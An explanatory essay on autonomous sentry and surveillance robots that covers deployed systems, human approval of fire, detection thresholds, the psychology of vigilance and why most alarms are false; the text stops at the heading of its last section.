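# Autonomous sentry and surveillance robots and the problem of supervising them

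## What robot sentries are and which parts of guard duty they take over

A robot sentry is a fixed or mobile machine that watches an area, detects intruders and reports or responds to them without a guard beside it. Robot sentries range from machine-gun turrets on the borders of South Korea and the Gaza Strip to unarmed wheeled robots that patrol warehouses and car parks at night. Armies, border forces and private companies buy them for guard work that is long, repetitive and mostly uneventful.

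Most of these machines still have a human operator, who assesses alarms and directs one or more robots from a control room that may be a few kilometres away or in another city. The supervision ratio is the number of robots one operator is responsible for at the same time. Much of the economic case for robot sentries depends on raising this ratio, because a robot that needs its own full-time operator may keep a guard out of danger but saves no wages.

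The word "autonomous" causes confusion because people use it for different abilities. Gage (1995), in *UGV History 101*, a survey of unmanned ground vehicles from a US Navy laboratory, calls a vehicle autonomous if it determines its own course with its own sensors and computers, and teleoperated if a person steers it from outside. "Supervisory control" covers the many mixtures of the two. These terms describe only how the vehicle is driven. A robot can be autonomous in Gage's sense and do nothing about an intruder except transmit a picture, while newspapers use the same word for a gun that selects its own targets. It is therefore clearer to ask which part of the guard's job the machine does unaided.

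### The watch cycle

Guard duty has four steps: detect, assess, decide and respond. A soldier on a fence line at night hears something move in the scrub (detect). He points a thermal sight at it and works out whether it is a deer, a lost patrol or an infiltrator (assess). He decides whether to keep still, challenge the figure or call his commander (decide), and then he shouts, radios or shoots (respond). He does all of this himself, often within seconds, and remembers at each step what he noticed at the one before. A robot sentry splits these steps between machines and people who may be far apart.

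Machines can take over detection more fully than any other part of guard duty. A camera, thermal imager, radar or buried sensor produces a continuous signal, and software raises an alarm when the signal changes in a way that resembles a person, so in principle nobody has to watch until then. But at Nahal Oz, an Israeli base beside the Gaza Strip, soldiers were still detecting people by eye when a reporter visited for Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016). The cameras let them work away from the fence, but each soldier still had to watch three screens with five views apiece. When someone came too close to the fence, she marked the spot with a red diamond, which set off a siren in the room.

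Assessment is becoming partly automatic. South Korea's planned border system would classify moving objects, compare them with earlier patterns, grade the risk and warn an operator, according to *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Soldiers would operate the system instead of serving as the border's main means of detection. The article also warns that such software can confuse animals with people and may work less well in rain and fog. Unclear cases therefore go to an operator who has only the picture to judge by and cannot move for a better view. A mobile robot or a drone can partly make up for that by bringing a second camera to the place.

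Armies and manufacturers generally say that a person decides whether to shoot at someone. On unarmed sites, the owner can decide in advance how to respond to intruders. For example, a rule might be to play a recorded warning to anyone inside the fence after ten at night and call the duty guard, which leaves little to decide at the time.

Robot sentries can respond to a trespasser with light, a loudspeaker and, in armed systems, gunfire, but detaining the person remains a human guard's job. *Security Robots*, the sales page of the wheeled patrol robot maker SMP Robotics, leaves physical confrontation with an intruder to a security guard.

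### The main kinds

The best-known fixed armed sentry robot is the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. It weighs 117 kilograms, stands about 1.2 metres high and costs roughly $200,000. Its heat and motion detectors pick up possible threats and alert a command centre, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. Human overseers then choose a response, which the robot can sometimes carry out itself, reportedly with a light machine gun (The Register, 2007). Samsung and outside observers have disagreed over whether the gun can also fire without a person's command.

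Israel's Sentry Tech is a remotely fired border turret. Its Hebrew name, Roeh-Yoreh, means "sees-shoots". The guns sit in pillboxes along the Gaza fence, and fibre-optic cable carries their pictures to an operations room, where soldiers identify a target and fire, according to Egozi's *Automated border*. The turret can keep itself aimed at a target, but a soldier has to pull the trigger, so it is less automated than the article's title suggests. The soldiers who operate it also guide troops on the ground and fire the guns only at times, as Israel Defense's *Courage Under Fire* recounts.

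Patrol vehicles carry their sensors to the intruder. The Guardium, a joint product of Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit Systems, is a 1.4-tonne vehicle with cameras, radar and microphones that drives a programmed route or takes remote commands. The US Army and Navy built a similar system for warehouses and storage yards, the Mobile Detection Assessment and Response System (MDARS). Its robots patrol at random within an assigned area, look for intruders, fire and flooding, and read radio tags on the stock to check for missing items. *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, by Laird, Everett and colleagues, describes how one console coordinates several of these robots.

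Robots that guard private sites are typically unarmed. Knightscope's K5 is five feet tall, weighs 300 pounds and follows planned routes. When the K5 launched, Vision Systems Design described it as having a video camera, thermal sensors, a laser rangefinder, radar, air-quality sensors and a microphone. Other companies put similar sensors on four-legged robots, which handle stairs and kerbs better.

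A docked drone sits in a charging station on site and flies out on a schedule or when another sensor raises an alarm. In the watch cycle, it is used mainly for assessment, because it can reach a far corner of a large yard before a guard can. The American company Asylon flies security drones and runs ground robots for its clients from one remote operations centre.

The simplest kind is the sensor tower or camera post, which neither moves nor shoots. In *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Majumdar reports that South Korea finished installing new thermal cameras for its 22nd Infantry Division and some coastal units in December 2024. The cameras, which can run image-analysis software, cover the first step of the cycle and perhaps part of the next, and soldiers do the rest.

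### From PROWLER to 2026

ROBART I, developed at the US Naval Postgraduate School in 1981, is generally regarded as the first autonomous security robot. It could not determine its absolute position. It moved from room to room using the rooms' relative positions and found its charger by homing in on an infrared beacon. Gage describes two robots that followed. The Denning Sentry, an indoor commercial robot, consumed several million dollars before its maker went out of business. Robot Defense Systems built the PROWLER, an outdoor robot on a six-wheeled diesel chassis. It followed a programmed patrol path and sent video by microwave link to an operator, who could override its computers. In an October 1984 test for the US Army, it drove itself along a fence line that had needed slight modification first. The company demonstrated remote missile and machine-gun fire from the vehicle in 1985 and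 was gone by 1986.

In December 1987 the US Congress barred weapons on robots, and an Army programme for remote-controlled anti-tank vehicles switched to reconnaissance. American work on sentries went largely into unarmed guarding, especially MDARS, which by 1995 had demonstrated simultaneous control of two robots patrolling inside a warehouse. South Korea's government began funding an armed sentry, the SGR-A1, in 2003 and had prototypes by 2006, and Israel began installing another, Sentry Tech, in 2007. Knightscope presented the K5 a few years later.

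How much of this is still at work in 2026? The answer is patchier than the fame of the machines would suggest.

South Korea has kept the number of SGR-A1s secret. Stilwell, in *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ*, treats them as deployed, but the article doesn't establish their current state. Accounts of the country's 2026 border plans focus on cameras, sensors and drones, and South Korea is visibly expanding its sensor posts. According to UA.News' *South Korea plans border guard brigades*, which cites the Korea Herald, the army intends to finish modernising its frontline surveillance by 2028 and to have an AI-based system for managing border operations by 2033.

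Sentry Tech was in use on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked across the Gaza fence and put many of the guns out of action. An operator who got one working again that day called it "an old system" in Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*. Israel kept buying remotely fired guns after the attack. About a year later, Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, citing Israeli Army Radio, described plans for dozens more in the West Bank, with production already under way. In July 2026, *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) cited reports by human rights groups and Gaza-based journalists of 23 cranes with remotely operated machine guns inside Gaza. Its publisher, Novara Media, campaigns openly on the subject. The Jerusalem Post reported an Israeli order for a 15-kilogram remote weapon station, suitable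 for fixed posts, with delivery in the second half of 2026 to counter drones on the northern border. These reports give good reason to think that Israel still relies on remotely fired guns. The condition of the original turrets on the Gaza fence is less certain, because the five upgrades to that fence described in The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border*, from November 2026, do not include them.

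The Guardium's makers closed their joint company in 2016, though the army kept the vehicles at the time. A newer vehicle, the Jaguar, has since patrolled the Gaza border with a machine gun that soldiers control from a remote command post, according to Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action*. MDARS moved from warehouses to the more demanding job of guarding a nuclear materials storage site, as described in Robohub's *American nuclear materials storage site guarded by robots*. That article and the launch coverage of the K5 are too old to show that either robot is still on duty in 2026. Commercial patrol robots are still on the market. SMP Robotics marketed its current model in 2025 and claims customers in more than 15 countries.

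### Approval, veto and full autonomy

Under human approval, the machine acts only after a person says yes. Under human veto, it acts unless a person stops it in time. Under full autonomy, it acts with nobody in a position to approve or stop it. Military writers often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, respectively.

The labels "autonomous" and "human-controlled" make sense only for individual actions, because the same robot can be under different degrees of human control for different actions. PROWLER's operator could veto its driving. An unarmed patrol robot may drive and report with full autonomy but need approval before it plays a warning.

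Approval and veto differ most when nobody answers. If an operator is busy with another alarm, a gun that needs approval doesn't fire, and the intruder may get through. A gun that fires unless vetoed will shoot, possibly at a farmer. An owner who switches from approval to veto therefore shifts the risk of an operator's inattention from the guarded site to the person in front of the gun.

Approval can involve very different amounts of human judgement. Isabella Sanger, the operator who revived the gun on 7 October, told Ynet that she got clearance, fired and missed, took a colleague's advice to wait, aimed at the point where the men would reach the fence, and fired again when they arrived. i24NEWS's *מכ"ם במקום מצלמה, רשת במקום גדר* ("Radar instead of a camera, a network instead of a fence") presented a proposal from Israel Aerospace Industries in January 2026 in which a commander marks areas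 on a tablet and the system sends out drones and vehicles by itself. It prompts the operator only at the final identification, to press a button and approve fire. The article reads like promotion and offers no trial results. Both arrangements count as human approval, but the operator in the second has done none of the searching or aiming and has to rely on what the system reports.

Fully autonomous guns are used mainly against airborne targets. Naval guns have long engaged incoming missiles automatically, and in May 2025 Ukrainian media credited a turret called Sky Sentinel with shooting down an attack drone without human input. For guns that face people, whether a human must approve firing can depend on the gun's settings, which an inspection of the hardware would not reveal. The South Korean firm DoDAAM built its Super aEgis II turret to be able to fire automatically, but says every customer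 has configured it to require human confirmation.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A robot sentry can be right or wrong in more than one way. A hit is an intruder that the machine reports, and a miss is an intruder that it does not report. A false alarm is a report with no intruder. (The remaining case, no intruder and no report, is what happens nearly all the time.)

Detection software in effect scores each event by how much it resembles an intruder. How many intruders it detects and how many false alarms it raises depend on its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the scores of real intruders and of background events such as deer, rain and blowing branches are, and it depends on the sensor, the software and the weather. The threshold is the score above which the machine raises an alarm, and somebody chooses it. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also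 causes more false alarms.

The table gives invented numbers for two imaginary cameras. Each is tested on 100 staged intrusions and 1,000 harmless events, first at a low threshold and then at a high one.

| Camera and threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera, low threshold | 84 | 16 | 159 |
| Old camera, high threshold | 50 | 50 | 23 |
| New camera, low threshold | 98 | 2 | 159 |
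| New camera, high threshold | 84 | 16 | 23 |

Raising the threshold on the old camera removes 136 false alarms but misses 34 more intruders. Only a camera with better sensitivity can reduce false alarms without missing more intruders. At its high threshold, the new camera catches as many intruders as the old one did at its low threshold, with about a seventh of the false alarms.

The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"):

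*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The old camera's *d′* is 1 − (−1) = 2 at its low threshold and 0 − (−2) = 2 at its high threshold, so changing the threshold did not change *d′*. The new camera's *d′* is 3 in both rows. The calculation assumes that the scores of intruders and background events follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real sensors.

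Vendors' and ministries' claims about false alarms need careful reading, because anyone can cut false alarms by raising a threshold. South Korea's procurement agency says its new thermal cameras have reduced the vulnerabilities that false alarms and weak detection caused in the ageing equipment. That may well be true, but an outsider would need the hits and the false alarms from the same trial to tell how much of the change comes from better cameras and how much from an adjusted setting. Majumdar notes that the agency had earlier declined a request from Janes for more information about the cameras. Checking Samsung's 2007 assurance that the SGR-A1 could pick out genuine intruders and ignore false alarms would require the same two figures.

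### Why owners buy them

Armies most readily cite danger to soldiers as the reason for using robots. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean landmine injured three South Korean soldiers who were clearing a route in the DMZ. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the following month the army chief of staff, Gen. Kim Kyu-ha, proposed sending robots and drones on dangerous missions there. The American commander in Korea, Gen. Xavier Brunson, agreed that they could reduce risk but wanted thorough testing, and the South Korean authorities are studying how to keep such machines from straying over the demarcation line. The injured soldiers were not on sentry duty, but the same argument applies to guard work. The US Air Force made it in 2008, when *AFRL Demonstrates Robotic Perimeter Security System* (Burnette, 2008) described a robot that let security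 forces check a breached perimeter from a safe distance.

Another motive is a shortage of recruits, and in South Korea it may now matter more. The Register cited falling birth rates as a motive for the SGR-A1 as early as 2007. Spider's Web puts the country's active forces at about 560,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in mid-2025. The defence minister's plan to cut frontline guard troops from 22,000 to about 6,000, described in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops* (Yun, 2026), responds to the same decline. Private security firms can find guards but cannot keep them. *Humans + Robots + AI* (Crowley, 2024), a post on Asylon's company blog, gives annual turnover of 100 to 300 per cent, while Robohub says it is often above 400 per cent. These estimates are too far apart to establish much more than that turnover is very high.

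Cost is easier to estimate. Crowley gives American guards' median pay as $16.79 an hour. At that rate, keeping one guard at a post around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, costs about $147,000 in wages before the security firm adds its overheads and margin. A robot that fully replaced that post could be expensive and still pay for itself. Gage wrote in 1995 that site owners can work out whether a robot is worth buying because they already know what theft and guards cost them. He added that robots don't take part in inside jobs.

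Robots also don't tire. Gage observed that unmanned vehicles "do not get bored during long hours of surveillance". Huh Kwang-hak, a Samsung Techwin spokesman quoted by Stilwell, argued that soldiers fall asleep or lose concentration, and that the company's robots leave no room for human laziness. Huh was selling robots, but people do lose alertness on long watches. His argument holds for the whole system only if no tired person is monitoring the robots.

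Vendors disagree about whether security robots still need human operators. SMP Robotics tells buyers that "the operator behind the monitor screen is already in the past", because its robots detect intrusions themselves. Crowley predicts that in the near to medium term robots and AI "will not directly replace human capability", and describes a staffed operations centre that has run more than 100,000 patrols remotely. Knightscope's co-founder similarly suggested at the K5's launch that guards could direct a "herd" of robots. All of these are sales claims, and each suits what the company sells. SMP sells and leases machines, which are harder to sell if customers must also hire operators, while Asylon's product includes the operators. Even with SMP's robots, somebody presumably has to watch the screen, since an older passage on the company's page says that their video and technical condition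 appear on a dashboard at a laptop or a central monitoring station. SMP's software supports up to 50 robots at a single facility.

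## Why human guards lose alertness and where the problem goes

The Samsung spokesman who promised sentries without human laziness identified a real weakness in human guards but was wrong to call it laziness. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, describes British radar observers who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, looking for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Psychologists now use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as time on watch increases.

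### Mackworth's clock

In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the watcher had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo as about 12 in half an hour, so the pointer skipped once in every 100 to 150 movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

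*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a modest decline in accuracy, of about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Noyes notes that the radar operators Mackworth had studied were working eight-hour shifts.

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break restored performance completely. He also had some people wait for a telephone message while they watched. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their performance then improved sharply. Warning people to expect more skips whenever a second display showed an aircraft in a "danger zone" made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the improvement after the phone call to the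 interruption and say that urging people to be attentive had no effect. If they are right, a half-hour break will help a guard more than an order to be careful.

Jumping spiders show a similar decline over about twelve minutes of watching, and caffeine reduces it, which counts against laziness as an explanation.

Watching a fence is harder than watching Mackworth's clock because real intruders are far rarer than the clock's skips. It is easier in that a skip is over at once, while a man crossing a field may stay in view for a minute. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal remains visible. That should help a guard with one camera view more than a guard with fifteen, like the soldiers at Nahal Oz, because a guard with fifteen may not look at the right one in time.

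### Unseen or unreported

A guard may fail to report an intruder because he can't tell the person from a bush, or because he half sees someone and decides it is probably nothing. People, like detection software, have both a sensitivity to intruders and a threshold for raising an alarm.

See and colleagues tried to establish whether people on watch become less sensitive to signals or stricter about what they report. Their 1995 meta-analysis pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last parts of the watch by a measure of the scatter in the scores. The average result was 0.73 and the median 0.55, so sensitivity usually fell. Reviewers in the 1970s had mostly concluded that sensitivity stayed the same and watchers simply became stricter.

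Watchers lost the most sensitivity when harmless events came quickly and they had to compare a brightness or loudness with a remembered standard. On such tasks, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at 60 events a minute. When each event contained everything needed to judge it, a faster pace increased the loss only for digits and other symbols. If these results carry over to guard duty, a guard looking for a small change in the thermal image of a still hillside should keep most of his sensitivity and mainly become more reluctant to report. On a windy night, with something moving every second, he should lose sensitivity as well.

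Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that some of the measured loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. Most watchers raise hardly any false alarms to begin with. When they become stricter about what they report, the recorded number of false alarms cannot fall any further, and the calculation wrongly attributes the change to sensitivity.

A hypothetical watcher whose true sensitivity (*d′*) stays at 4 can appear to become less sensitive when he has only become stricter about what he reports. Early on he reports 84 per cent of signals and 0.13 per cent of harmless events, and later 69 per cent and 0.02 per cent. With 300 harmless events in each period, he will probably raise no false alarms in either. Researchers cannot calculate *d′* from a rate of zero, so they commonly count half a false alarm instead, here a rate of 1 in 600, which gives a *z* of about −2.9. Subtracting this from the *z*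 of his hit rate gives a calculated *d′* of 1.0 + 2.9 = 3.9 early on and 0.5 + 2.9 = 3.4 later.

He may also have stopped looking for a while. McCarley and Yamani (2021) tested people with signals of different strengths to separate such lapses from the other causes. They found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses. The following year, another group applied the method to a larger set of data and found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity. A 2026 conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, again found a change of threshold. Klein and Feltmate still consider it unwarranted to dismiss sensitivity loss in all watch tasks, and one poster is weak evidence against the older studies. But recent work leans towards stricter thresholds and lapses.

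If a guard has become too strict about what to report, a control room supervisor can tell them to report every doubtful shape and accept more false alarms as a result. That instruction doesn't help when the guard isn't looking at the screens.

### Rare intruders

People also miss things simply because they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. In searches of this kind the picture stays up until the person answers, so a badly timed blink cannot explain the difference.

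Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the tool but had already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
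| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people in the experiment could correct their responses, rarity no longer had a statistically reliable effect. An alarm screen that lets operators reopen a clip they have just dismissed would therefore be a simple precaution. It would help most where operators clear alarms within a few seconds, as the people in the experiment did.

People can miss targets much more often when the targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

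Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much stricter about reporting them, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high. The shift was also larger when people were told after every picture whether they were right. Guards seldom find out about the intruders they missed, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. However, most of the experiments had a target in 2 to 5 per cent of pictures, and intruders are much rarer than that at a quiet fence.

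One possible remedy is to plant known targets among the real pictures and tell operators afterwards whether they spotted them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this and found fewer misses, but mostly for the kind of target planted. Operators tested only with walking men may therefore not get better at noticing someone who crawls.

### Exhausted or wandering attention

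Psychologists disagree about why alertness fades during a watch. Some think watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. Others think it is so dull that the watcher's mind wanders.

Supporters of the exhaustion account point out that people who have done watch tasks rate them as mentally demanding. Grier (2003) cites high scores on NASA's workload questionnaire against the older view that such tasks demand too little of people. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, quotes three researchers who concluded that "under load is a myth". The effects of pace and memory also fit this account. If dullness were the only problem, a faster task that demanded more memory should keep people more alert, but it often makes them less alert. However, the ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring is also tiring, so a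 wandering mind could produce the same scores.

Some evidence for wandering attention comes from a test in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Robertson and colleagues found in 1997 that people who made more wrong presses also had more everyday slips of attention. Bedi and colleagues (2024) objected that the errors reflect being too ready to press, and that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the test to measure vigilance. The recent evidence for lapses and Mackworth's phone call are better support, the latter because one short message should not restore an exhausted supply of attention.

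Another explanation, which Gawron calls the vicious circle, does not depend on tiredness or boredom. A watcher judges how common signals are partly from how often she has reported one. If she has reported few, she expects few and needs stronger evidence before reporting the next. She then misses the faint ones, which lowers her estimate again. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for the related idea that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and gradually adjust. Training can make this worse. New operators have usually just practised on frequent signals, and their detection falls more steeply than that of experienced operators. Training with fewer signals reduced the fall.

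Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will prove sufficient, because each fits some of the evidence and several causes can operate at once. The explanations still lead to overlapping practical advice, since short watches with real breaks make sense whether a guard's attention is exhausted or has wandered.

### Night work and sleep loss

A guard on a night shift may be short of sleep before the watch begins, and changing guards every half hour will not make up for a roster that causes this. Researchers usually measure the effect of sleep loss with a test in which a person presses a key as soon as a timer appears, and any response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. According to the studies Klein and Feltmate review, losing about four hours of sleep, or a whole night, causes moderate to large impairments. Tests lasting only three minutes detect them.

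In 2007 a guard at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, filmed colleagues asleep on duty, and a New York television station told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the footage. The commission had received a written complaint about sleeping guards that March and passed it to Exelon, the plant's operator, which did not substantiate it. After the footage, the commission's inspectors confirmed that guards had been inattentive on several occasions. Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut, the company that employed the guards.

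The guards were in a "ready room", where they waited between patrols to respond to any intrusion. The case is evidence that guards can fall asleep on standby, but not of Mackworth's effect, because they weren't watching for anything. It still applies to robot sentries because a robot that does the watching leaves its operator on standby for more of the time.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation does not remove such problems. She was writing about industrial processes where computers had taken over most of the control and a person remained in case something went wrong.

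1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.
2. Checking means watching for rare faults. Mackworth's work suggests that even a highly motivated person cannot do this well for more than about half an hour.
3. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. The machine now does the routine work that used to provide the practice.
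4. Taking over also requires knowing what is going on. Someone who has been running the process already knows, while someone summoned by an alarm has to find out first.
5. The machine needs help mostly when something unusual has happened, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than ordinary running of the process required.

Bainbridge concluded that a more advanced system may depend more on its human operator, and that the systems that need human help least often may require the most operator training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to engineers who treat variability in human performance as a defect, arguing that their procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances. A site owner who replaces guards because they are inconsistent will still want someone who can improvise when, for example, a flood has moved the fence.

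Much of this applies to a guard who moves from a fence to a screen. Knightscope meant its K5 patrol robot to take over a dull outdoor job, but its co-founder Stacy Stephens told Rash (2014), in *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun*, that "somebody needs to be assigned to receive alerts" and respond if necessary. That person might get a clip of something grey beside a post without knowing what a guard at the fence would know, such as which gate rattles in the wind, where deer cross, or that dogs had started barking earlier. Because the robot handles the obvious cases, a larger share of those left to the guard are doubtful. If the robot is usually right, the guard may also check its reports less carefully.

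The argument is weaker if the machine calls the operator only for real events. She then has no empty picture to watch, so Mackworth's findings no longer apply to her main task. Intruders are also no longer rare among the pictures she judges, since nearly every alarm shows one. Bainbridge thought that automatic alarms would have to do the monitoring, and asked who would notice when the alarm system itself failed. Knightscope partly addresses this by deploying at least two robots together "so they can keep eyes on each other". One robot may detect that the other has stopped moving, but neither is likely to detect an intruder whom their shared software cannot recognise.

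The operator must also be fit to act when the alarm sounds. In a British experiment, naval ratings did much worse on tests of reaction time, arithmetic and coordination in the first 15 minutes after being woken at night than they did by day. An intruder may get from the fence to the building in less time. An owner who relies on alarms to wake a sleeping guard has to allow for the minutes before the guard can think clearly, or pay someone to stay awake.

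Bainbridge's premise that automation deprives operators of practice fits guarding less well than it fits a chemical plant. A guard at one quiet fence may go months without seeing an intruder. An operator who receives alarms from twenty sites could judge more real intrusions in a week than that guard does in a year. She would get better at reading images if her employer told her how each case turned out, though she would know less about any one site and might never practise confronting an intruder in person.

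## How the machine detects an intruder and why most of its alarms are false

An operator would avoid most of the trouble with long watches if the machine alerted her only to real intruders. In 2020, however, the system on South Korea's northern border sounded a false alarm every four and a half minutes, on average, at each company outpost. Poor equipment was partly to blame, but intruders are so rare that even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms.

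### From the fence to the alarm

The alarms came from the army's general outposts (GOPs), which guard the fence along the southern edge of the Demilitarized Zone. *Exploratory Study on the Success Factors of the GOP Scientific Guard System* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the equipment the army installed there in 2015 and 2016. Cameras watch the approaches by day and night. Optical cable or other sensors on the fence detect cutting and climbing. A control system in the operations room steers the cameras, shows where something has happened and passes the alarm to neighbouring and higher units.

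A fibre-optic fence sensor sends light along a cable fixed to the fence. Shaking the cable changes the light that reaches the far end, and cutting it stops the light. Software compares the shaking with the patterns that people cause. A climber produces a run of uneven jolts in one place, while wind tends to shake a long stretch of fence at once. A gust rattling one loose panel or a heavy bird landing on the top wire can look much like a climber.

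The operator also needs to know where to look after an alarm. In *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, a column in the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy, Yang criticises the border system for a detection range of about 50 metres on the central and western front and 30 metres on the eastern front, compared with a few metres at civilian airports. This range is apparently the length of fence that one alarm covers. If so, the operator has to search up to 50 metres of fence by camera, and a bird that set off the alarm may have left by then.

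Some robot sentries, including Israel's Guardium patrol vehicle, also carry radar. Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to measure an object's distance. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works as well in darkness as in daylight, and fog affects it little. But moving branches and heavy rain also return echoes, and a deer's echo can be about as strong as a person's. Hills and dense woods block the radio waves, so the radar can't detect objects behind them.

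A thermal camera forms its picture from the heat that objects give off, so it needs no light. A person shows up only if he is warmer or cooler than whatever is behind him. The contrast is strong on a winter night and can nearly vanish on a summer evening, when rocks and soil are still warm from the sun. A short-wave infrared camera records light just beyond the visible range that objects reflect from the moon, the night sky or a lamp. Its picture looks more like an ordinary photograph, and haze affects this camera less than it affects a normal one. Thick fog weakens the pictures from both infrared cameras because the droplets scatter or absorb the radiation.

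Darkness can greatly shorten a sensor's range. Dominguez and Cazalet, in *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*, describe a camera robot that travels along a rail at 5 metres a second. According to the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, South Korea's arms procurement agency, it can detect the movement of an object 30 centimetres square more than a kilometre away by day, but only a little over 200 metres away at night. A robot with those ranges, looking both ways along a straight fence, could watch two kilometres from one spot by day and about 400 metres at night. To cover the same two kilometres after dark, it would have to move back and forth, taking over five minutes each way.

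Cameras deliver pictures even when nothing is happening, so the software first looks for change. It keeps a running estimate of how bright each point in the scene normally is, subtracts this from the latest picture and groups neighbouring points that differ by more than a set amount. It discards groups that are too small to be a person. The estimate must adapt to sunrise and passing clouds. If it adapts too slowly, every shadow counts as movement, but if it adapts too fast, the software may start treating someone who has collapsed as part of the background. Swaying branches, rain and insects near the lens can all produce changes large enough to get through the size filter, and on a windy night they may do so constantly.

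Classification software then sorts the moving objects into people, animals, vehicles and everything else. Developers usually train a neural network for this on a large set of pictures that people have labelled. For each new picture, the network calculates a score for every category. Its accuracy depends heavily on distance. In a thermal camera picture that is 640 points wide and covers an angle of six degrees, a standing adult at 200 metres is about 15 points wide and 55 high. At one kilometre the same adult is 3 points wide and 11 high, and a deer facing the camera may look almost identical. DAPA's one-kilometre figure for the rail robot is for detecting movement, which is much easier than telling what is moving.

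Tracking software links an object in one picture to the same object in the next. It predicts where the object should appear, looks for it there, and drops anything that does not last or that moves in an impossible way. This removes raindrops, insects and flashes of reflected light. It also delays the alarm slightly, and the software may lose a person who passes behind trees and have to detect them again. A deer that wanders in and out of the bushes can produce one alarm or several, depending on how well the software links its appearances.

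The software raises an alarm if the tracked object's score as a person is above the threshold. Several earlier steps may already have discarded a real intruder. Suppose motion detection keeps 95 per cent of intruders, classification keeps 90 per cent of those, and tracking keeps 95 per cent of the remainder. The complete chain then detects 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81 per cent, of intruders. It also removes most harmless disturbances. Of 10,000 in a night, motion detection might pass 2,000, classification 40 and tracking 20. These invented numbers assume that the steps fail independently. Fog makes all the steps worse at once, so the detection rate in fog could be far below 81 per cent while the average for the year still looks acceptable.

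Owners can also combine sensors. Suppose a fence sensor and a camera each detect 90 per cent of intruders. If either one can raise the alarm, the pair detects up to 99 per cent, but the operator receives the false alarms of both. If the alarm sounds only when both are triggered, the pair detects about 81 per cent and most of the false alarms disappear. Requiring both helps less in a storm, because the wind that shakes the fence also shakes the branches in front of the camera.

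Seasons change the balance between misses and false alarms even if nobody touches the settings. Summer leaves hide people and move in the wind. In winter the view is clearer and the thermal contrast better, but snow changes how the whole scene looks. A threshold set in February may therefore be wrong in July, and Yang reports that there have been calls to repeat performance tests in different seasons. Korean researchers have proposed improvements such as artificial intelligence for bad weather, magnetic fence sensors in place of the optical ones, and designs that combine several types of sensor. Hardly any of this work had reached the system in use when Kim and colleagues reviewed it.

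### Why rare intruders make most alarms false

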